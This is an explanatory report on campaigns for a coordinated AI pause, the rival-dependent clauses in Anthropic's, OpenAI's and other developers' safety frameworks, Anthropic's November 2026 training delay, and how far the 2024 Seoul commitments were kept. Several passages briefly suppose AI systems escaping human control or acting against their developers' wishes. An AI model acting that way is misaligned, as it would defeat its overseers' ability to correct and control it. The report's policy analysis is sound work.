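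None of the marchers' versions defines a frontier model. PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but the leading developers have long since passed that point. A pause on releases alone would be easy to observe, but it would let companies keep training stronger models for their own use. Trazzi's stated fear is of AI that automates AI research and improves itself, which could happen inside a company that releases nothing. To address this fear, a pause would have to cover training and probably some research. Existing models could stay available, and Sloan argued that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing them.

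The marchers' wording also sets no end date. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause, while PauseAI wants a halt to last until developers know how to build such systems safely and under democratic control. Anthropic wrote of pausing "temporarily". A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticised Anthropic for giving no exit criteria, such as how well researchers must understand a model's inner workings before development resumes, or who would verify that understanding. Duration affects whether companies can sign, because a rival that cheated during a longer halt would have more time to build a lead. A company might accept six months on trust but want far stronger checks for an indefinite halt.

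### Is a promise that may never take effect worth having?

Critics of the 2025 hunger strike objected that the major companies would almost certainly never all agree to stop unless the US government made them, so Hassabis's promise would only show where he stood. Supporters replied that the demand was deliberately easy for Google DeepMind to accept, and that its agreement would bring the campaign publicity.

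A company's reason for not committing to a pause may be more informative than its signature, since a company that planned to cheat would sign as readily as an honest one. Anthropic's reason was that nobody can yet check whether rivals have stopped. OpenAI's view that governments should set the rules is a reason not to decide the industry's pace alone, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't say what it would do if every rival stopped.

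Executives could also use the promise as an excuse to continue at full speed, telling employees and reporters that their company is ready to stop and is only waiting for the others. Campaigners can fairly reply that executives were already saying this without having signed anything, so a signature at least adds an obligation. But the obligation is empty if the signatory does nothing to make a joint pause more likely. A stronger demand would require signatories to work toward one, for example by paying for verification research, opening talks with named rivals or, as critics of the hunger strike preferred, publicly asking governments to stop everyone. Anthropic's offer to help build checking systems was a step of this kind, although The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the company had not been specific about what it would do.

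Companies can also dispute which rivals have to pause. The campaigners' demand was a single short sentence, which was easy to print on a banner but did not name the companies. A company that would rather not pause can therefore point to a competitor that has been left out, and it will usually be able to find one. Naming the companies in the text would prevent most of these disputes, but the list would go out of date when a new competitor appeared. The signatories could revise it at fixed intervals and keep the existing promise in force in the meantime.

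### Four executives or a treaty

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as executives make it sound. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who have all called AI a huge risk. They are also rich, powerful and unusually good at getting their way. Grace asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four met and decided they wanted one, and whether they could win over the other people they needed or work out how to check on one another. Grace also asks whether China's leader is really beyond reason, or whether the executives have nothing he wants.

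Grace's questions are useful because people often stop at "coordination is hard" before anyone has tried to coordinate. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out supports Grace's case for at least two of the four. But the answers may still be unfavourable. Hassabis runs one division of a much larger company, and all four need investors to keep paying for computing power. Some of the four also distrust each other deeply. In the week of the Davos meeting, according to Transformer, OpenAI publicly accused Musk of "trying everything he can to slow down OpenAI for his personal benefit". OpenAI would have seen a proposal from Musk for a joint pause as another such attempt. Grace's argument is strongest as a reason to expect executives to attempt talks and report what went wrong, which would give campaigners a specific obstacle to work on.

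PauseAI puts more faith in governments. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes divide companies and states into those unaware of catastrophic risk, those that would stop if others did, and those willing to risk everyone's lives to win. A conditional promise can help the second group, but members of the third will never volunteer, and just one of them can keep the condition from being met. A treaty could bind them against their will. The one da Rui and Fournes propose would ban training the most capable systems, with ways to verify compliance and a permanent body to enforce it.

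PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It also proposes a shortcut through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train advanced models, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that AI development would stop if any one of the three stopped supplying the industry.

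A treaty is much harder to obtain than a promise from a chief executive. da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for one:

- a public mandate that rewards leaders for signing
- enough agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible course
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal framework ready for use
- the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action

They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but said she needed more public support before she could act. PauseAI had by then spent less than $600,000 in three years, very little for building a movement in more than 15 countries.

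The two approaches can work together. PauseAI UK asked executives to promise support for a pause under an international treaty. A company that had made this promise would find it awkward to lobby against such a treaty later. But the promise puts no pressure on a government that has not started negotiating, and at Davos, Transformer saw little prospect of talks starting while the great powers were quarrelling.

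### A walkout by researchers

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge for individual employees that would bypass executives and governments. Each would promise to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed the same statement. Signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal follows the example of synthetic biology researchers, who voluntarily stopped work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

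The proposal names seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It leaves N and K open and would start with a survey of employees to find out what they might accept. A secure website would then collect real names and keep them secret until the trigger. It would also publish a running total for each company, without naming the company, so that researchers could see the trigger approaching and prepare for it.

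Choosing N is difficult. Suppose it were 50. If 500 people signed at each of six companies but only 49 at the seventh, 3,049 researchers would have signed and nobody would stop work. If all seven companies reached 50, one with a thousand researchers might lose only 5% of them and barely slow down. A threshold set as a share of each company's research staff would suit companies of different sizes better, but outsiders would need to know how many researchers each company employs. Because the condition counts signatures, a researcher could also sign and then stay at work after colleagues had left. Publishing the names then would put some pressure on signatories to keep their word.

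The website would have to confirm where each person works without alerting the employer, and the proposal concedes that no method of checking a work email address is free of risk. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Employees of Chinese companies might face government scrutiny. One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow progress much if progress depended mainly on computing power and data. The commenter also estimated that xAI and other companies outside the top group were only two to five months behind, so a year-long halt would need xAI's staff to join. The proposal's author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

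The pledge might be useful even if it were never triggered, because the totals would show how many insiders were willing to give something up to slow the race. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months later, which showed support inside the companies for coordination. But that letter asked the US government to act and did not commit signers to leaving their desks.

### From company offices to City Hall

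By September 2026, Amodei and Altman were calling for governments to help slow AI development, but the federal government had not responded. Stop the AI Race concluded that another appeal to the companies would achieve little and that a local authority might act first. The group called a Thursday-morning march from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall and invited AI company employees to take part. The marchers would ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in San Francisco.

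The new demand dropped the condition that had made the old one attractive, which was that every rival would pause too. A city order would bind OpenAI and Anthropic equally, which would deal with competition between them. But it would not bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London or any Chinese company, and the San Francisco companies could try to move the work elsewhere. Developers would therefore have the same reason to resist it as any other unilateral pause. PauseAI had made a similar proposal for California in 2024, reasoning that nearly all the leading companies were based there, but acknowledged that no country or company would hold back for long if others did not.

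Few people seem to have come to the group's protests that month. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside a technology conference on September 17. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026), a hostile piece on a conservative website, described a small protest demanding emergency action. The city does not appear to have replied. KQED reported that the separate "Freeze AI Now" rallies in October also appealed to government, asking Congress for regulation.

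### How much credit do the protests deserve?

Stop the AI Race took credit for Hassabis's answer at Davos, telling supporters that "public pressure works". The timing is consistent with this claim, and the interviewer's question was close to the one Trazzi had asked outside Hassabis's office. But there is no evidence that the interviewer got the question from the protest, or that Hassabis would have answered differently without one. In his session with Amodei, Hassabis spoke in favour of a slower pace when asked about geopolitics and public backlash.

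The marchers are more likely to have influenced Anthropic's June statement, because it has the same structure as their demand and came less than three months after they stood outside the company's office. But anyone who fears both AI and losing a race could arrive at that structure independently, and Anthropic's stated reason was that AI was improving so quickly that humans risked losing control. There was also pressure from inside the industry, and an executive has more to fear from a thousand unhappy employees than from a few hundred marchers. By late July employees were making the case in public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

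The marches spread a clear version of the demand. Local journalists repeated it accurately, and it attracted at least one marcher, Sloan, whom a vaguer protest would have put off. This was a modest achievement, and the crowds were never much larger than 300 by any count. None of the four chief executives signed the promise in the form the marchers asked for, and nobody inside the companies has publicly credited the protests with changing a decision.

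## How do developers' own safety policies depend on what rivals do?

Several of the companies the marchers visited had already written conditions about rivals into their safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out how a company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most frontier developers publish one, and many promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would.

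A developer's safety policy can depend on rivals in two ways. Under a matching clause, the developer raises its safeguards if rivals raise theirs. Under an escape clause, it may lower its safeguards if rivals fail to keep up. A matching clause suits developers in an assurance game, who are willing to be careful if their rivals are. An escape clause protects a developer from falling behind a reckless rival because of its own precautions. It might also discourage recklessness, because a rival that fears disaster gains less by cutting corners if everyone else will then cut them too. But if the rival has no such fear, the clause won't deter it, and both developers will end up being careless.

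Developers usually defend escape clauses by citing marginal risk, the danger their own model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get help with a pathogen from a rival's model without safeguards, adding safeguards to a second, equally capable model prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker for the risk of AI systems escaping human control. If two developers each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so the second developer nearly doubles the danger.

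### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training more capable models or hold back their release. This commitment was unilateral, meaning it applied whether or not rivals did the same.

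From October 2024, a footnote qualified the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic says its safety policy changed what it did. To comply, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The policy's effect on rivals is harder to establish, because the British government was asking leading developers for their safety policies that same autumn, before its AI summit.

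Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended the company's unilateral promise to hold back. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever rivals do and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations in the policy's current version (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

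Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for all developers differ most for AI that can greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all its critical development work, AI systems that search those records for threats, and systematic checks on how its models behave. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the developer's models, and that even the developer's chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic can therefore complete its own plan without reaching the level of safety it recommends.

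### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason was the race. It argued that a careful developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that no developer had faced this situation yet, but thought it was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case to other companies and to governments, which had already acted more slowly than it had hoped.

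Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for any one company to implement alone. RAND, an American research institute, has described a level of security that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and judged it currently impossible. Anthropic considered keeping its promise formally intact by defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

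Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's move away from "hard commitments" in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He expected the move to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got a different impression.

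The 2024 footnote confirms that Karnofsky is right about the text. But his defence also means that the original promise gave rivals and the public less assurance than many of them thought. Anthropic can change the current policy just as freely, with its board's approval, and it revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Most of the revisions were small, but two changed the definition of the threshold for accelerated research.

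GovAI concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to have commitments it would not follow in practice. It valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the danger from its models every three to six months, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequate replacements. GovAI thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how rivals reacted.

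Critics of the change argue that a promise to hold back matters most when rivals are racing ahead, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened. They also doubt the company's motives. Anthropic had to file an S-1, a description of its business, before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of the business plan as building AI that improves itself, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to interpret its safety duties narrowly.

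By November some of Anthropic's former allies had turned against it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on self-improving AI. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

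### The competitor appendix

Anthropic replaced part of what it gave up with Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". The version in force since July 2026 has three clauses. The clause names in the left-hand column below are descriptions, not Anthropic's titles.

| Clause | What triggers it | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
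| Matching | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Upgrade | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

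A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, provided that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

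Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling a year's improvement, because each year's gains multiply those of the year before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, which together count as a ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, and AI would have to produce about that much in one year to meet the threshold.

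The lead clause requires Anthropic to use a lead over its rivals to work on safety, but does not require it to fall behind. Suppose it builds a highly capable model in January and has clear evidence that its rivals need another year. It must hold back unless it can show that the risk is contained. If a rival draws close in October, that requirement ends, and Anthropic may carry on even if it still can't show this.

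The matching clause comes closest to what the marchers asked for. It covers only competitors that have highly capable models or soon will, so a weak start-up cannot keep the clause from applying, but one reckless company at the frontier can. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had strong protections and a Chinese developer with an equally capable model did not, neither the matching clause nor the lead clause would apply. Anthropic would be left with the upgrade clause, which never forces a delay. The appendix therefore requires the least in the situation developers describe when they say they are in a race.

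Anthropic also decides for itself whether a clause applies. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes judgement calls about what the text means. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. A rival that wanted to trigger the matching clause would have to publish a convincing case for its own safety without knowing what Anthropic would accept as strong evidence.

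The appendix does not require Anthropic to announce that a clause has taken effect, or that it considered a clause and decided it did not apply. Anthropic must publish more when it uses rivals' behaviour as a reason to go ahead. If it judges that the industry's AI poses a high risk, but justifies continuing partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also explain how much the comparison affected the decision and what the company did to seek regulation.

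When this argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report. The trust helps choose the board and is meant to protect the company's public mission. This is a real check but perhaps a limited one, because Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

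### OpenAI's escape clause

OpenAI approached the problem from the other side. Its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards for models with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons, and stronger ones for models with "Critical" capability. It then allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions:

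- It must rigorously confirm that the risk has really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition ties the minimum to the least careful company. If protection were scored out of ten and a rival released a dangerous model with a score of two, OpenAI could meet the last condition with a three. Preventing such a fall would depend mostly on the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether the adjustment meets that condition. For misuse, OpenAI could argue that anyone it refused to help would turn to the rival. That argument would be harder to make about a model that might act against its developer's wishes.

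The requirement to publicly acknowledge a reduction in safeguards is valuable because it lets rivals, journalists and regulators challenge the decision, and because it makes an unannounced reduction a clear breach. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having High biological capability and applied the stronger safeguards rather than using the clause to avoid them.

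If developers knew exactly what their rivals were doing, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies could lead to much the same result. Each company would be careful when its rivals were careful and less careful otherwise. But developers usually don't know how safe their rivals are, and then the two policies differ. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it confirms that a rival has behaved badly, so uncertainty favours caution. Anthropic's duty to match its rivals begins only once it has strong evidence that all the relevant ones are behaving well, so uncertainty leaves it free to proceed, apart from the measures it has promised to take in any case.

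### The charter promise and other companies' conditions

OpenAI made a much more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to individual agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

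Such a promise could end a race without both sides having to pause, but the developer that kept it would give up a great deal. In the earlier example, a developer with a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100 holds a position worth 30, and it would lose all of this by helping its rival unless the two had agreed to share the proceeds. The charter does not offer the developer a share. It also does not establish who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, or how to estimate the rival's chance of success. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both present themselves as safety-conscious and work at the frontier, yet OpenAI is still competing with them. OpenAI could answer that neither is close enough, that neither shares its values, or that it is just as close itself, and outsiders cannot use the charter's wording to judge whether it is right.

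The condition in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is broader than OpenAI's escape clause. The company wrote that its adoption of certain safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the industry because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. Anthropic followed similar reasoning a year later when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

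Meta's framework, also from February 2025, depends on rivals too, but less visibly. Meta set its most serious thresholds by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If another company has already released a model that makes the attack possible, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it. A competitor's release can therefore raise the capability that Meta will tolerate, without Meta changing its rules or announcing anything.

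xAI's August 2025 framework relied heavily on fixed limits for its own models. For example, it aimed for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. What rivals do has no effect on that number. A limit of this kind is easier to check than a judgement about the whole industry, though it covers only the behaviour that the test measures.

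### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the same threshold that defines a highly capable model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the announcement through successive versions of the S-1. On November 2 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

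According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already observed. Acting on expectations is sensible, since a company that waits for clear results may act only after the acceleration has happened. But outsiders cannot assess forecasts that Anthropic has not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company crossed the threshold as early as July.

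The policy then required Anthropic to carry out its own plan for this threshold, some of which was already under way or complete. Anthropic had launched the ambitious security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on October 6 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses.

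Meeting the threshold also makes outside review more likely. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the danger, Anthropic must give a fuller version to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company, and the reviewer then publishes its assessment. Since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, the next one is due by about February 2027.

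None of these measures required Anthropic to stop or slow down. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would probably have required more. It treated the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress as a threshold with its own required safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The two versions define the threshold differently, and the company might have used its 2024 footnote to lower the requirement. Even so, the old policy would have required Anthropic to have the safeguards ready, delay, or publicly explain why it was doing neither.

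Appendix A could have forced a delay only through the lead clause or the matching clause. It is unclear whether either could apply yet, because both concern highly capable models and Anthropic had not said which future model it meant or when it would arrive. Even if such a model was imminent, the lead clause required clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one too, which would be hard to find with OpenAI and Google DeepMind so close. The matching clause required strong evidence that every competitor who would soon have such a model could contain the risk.

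Anthropic slowed down anyway. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but delaying training goes further because it also slows the company's own use of the next model.

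Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Amodei wants legislators to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic's could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Amodei called these steps voluntary and unilateral, and presented them as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The threshold announcement 20 days earlier may still have contributed, because the extra staff went to the kinds of work the policy calls for. Criticism from former allies is another possible cause.

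In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down alone and, unless the whole industry joined in, would do nothing beyond admitting embedded evaluators. The delay counts against that prediction. It also suggests that a short delay may harm a developer less than the race belief implies, because Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. However, investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, and the rise may also reflect rumours over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

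In the same essay, Amodei again rejected a pause in AI development. He added that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That commitment does not depend on what rivals do, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell when the company's belief has changed.

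## What did the 2024 Seoul commitments require, and who kept them?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising two governments that they would write down in advance what would make them stop. The commitments are a good test of an industry-wide pledge because each company had to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, and anyone can check whether it did.

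### How two governments got the signatures

Britain and South Korea announced the commitments on May 21, 2024, the opening day of the AI summit they hosted jointly in Seoul. Britain had hosted the previous summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

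The governments made signing easier by asking for something the leading companies already had. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the commitments to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The governments also had recent evidence that an earlier promise was failing. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

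Signing together eased each company's fear of falling behind, because it knew that its main American rivals were accepting the same text on the same day. They would all have to write a framework and admit in public that their products might be dangerous. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes South Korea's science minister as saying that safety "cannot be achieved by the efforts of a single country or company alone".

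Because Zhipu signed, the companies could also partly answer the objection that China would not hold back. But Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, and China itself declined to sign the governments' declaration there. On February 7, 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported four more signatories: the American companies Nvidia and Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the Chinese developers that American companies watch most closely, did not join. Chinese companies do have a separate set of AI safety commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found similar to the Seoul text on testing for severe threats and on openness about what models can do.

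### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments. Most combine a firm promise with wording that leaves the company room to decide what the promise means.

| What each company promised | Where it keeps discretion |
|---|---|
| To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | It assesses them before and during training only "as appropriate" |
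| To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain them and give examples | It sets the thresholds itself, and consults its government "as appropriate" |
| To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | It chooses the safeguards |
| Not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | It judges how much risk remains |
| To assign people and resources to keeping these promises | It decides how many |
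| To report publicly on how it is carrying them out | It may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose exposure would do disproportionate harm |
| To explain how outsiders help to assess its models and its compliance | It need only explain how they are involved, "if at all" |

The promise not to develop or deploy is by far the strongest. Although the companies signed together, each one promised to stop even if its rivals carried on. OpenAI and Anthropic have each had clauses in their own policies that let them lower safeguards when a rival is careless, but the Seoul text has no such exception.

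The text is looser about which models it covers. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this excludes a model slightly weaker than the best one available, even if that model could help someone build a biological weapon. A company's model could also stop being covered because a competitor had released a better one.

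No inspector checks whether the companies comply, and there is no penalty if they don't. The companies may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the commitments, said governments would have to add regulation. When Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory rules, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

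### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

The discretion helps explain why so many companies signed. In the earlier example of two rival developers, a developer lost 30 by pausing alone and 5, through bad publicity, by refusing a request. Suppose that in 2024 a developer expected to lose 1 by publishing a framework and saw a 5% chance that it would ever have to withhold a model. It would expect to lose 2.5 by signing (1 plus 5% of 30) and 5 by refusing, so it would sign.

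If its model later crosses the threshold, the 5% chance becomes a certainty. The developer now expects to lose the full 30 by withholding the model, unless it trusts its rivals to stop at the same point. It would still lose only about 5 by breaking the promise. It may lose even less by rewriting the framework before the model reaches the threshold, because few people read such documents closely. A pledge with distant thresholds and no penalties is therefore likely to attract many signatures at first and then weaken as models approach the thresholds.

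### Who published a framework?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, the list showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework.

| Record by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
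| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies broke the promise, which matches METR's list if neither company's document counts as keeping it.

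Many of the companies that complied did so close to the February 10, 2025 deadline or after it. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks in existence by November 2025 had been announced that year. xAI had only a draft in February and published its final version in August. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic.

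None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, though two of them had signed only days before the deadline. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in June 2026. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, had meanwhile signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A ban would be far more drastic than a framework, but calling for one requires nothing of Zhipu until governments act, whereas outsiders could hold the company to a published framework.

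Mistral had no framework either, and came last in the index. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises companies for letting anyone download their models, even though customers can then build in the safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it does not explain why Mistral had no framework. Meta also let anyone download its models when it signed at Seoul, and it published a framework.

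### What the frameworks contain

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a document that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable and responds to them, and who is in charge. Companies scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that the framework did not mention the matter. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first assessed each criterion, and others reviewed the assessment.

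The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The standard was deliberately high, drawing on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by borrowing from one another.

The companies scored lowest in some of the areas that matter most to the Seoul promises. They agreed in Seoul that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%, because companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. None promised to let outside evaluators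 publish their findings without interference.

The study has two limitations. Stelling and colleagues graded only the documents, so a careless company that writes well would outscore a careful one that writes little. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

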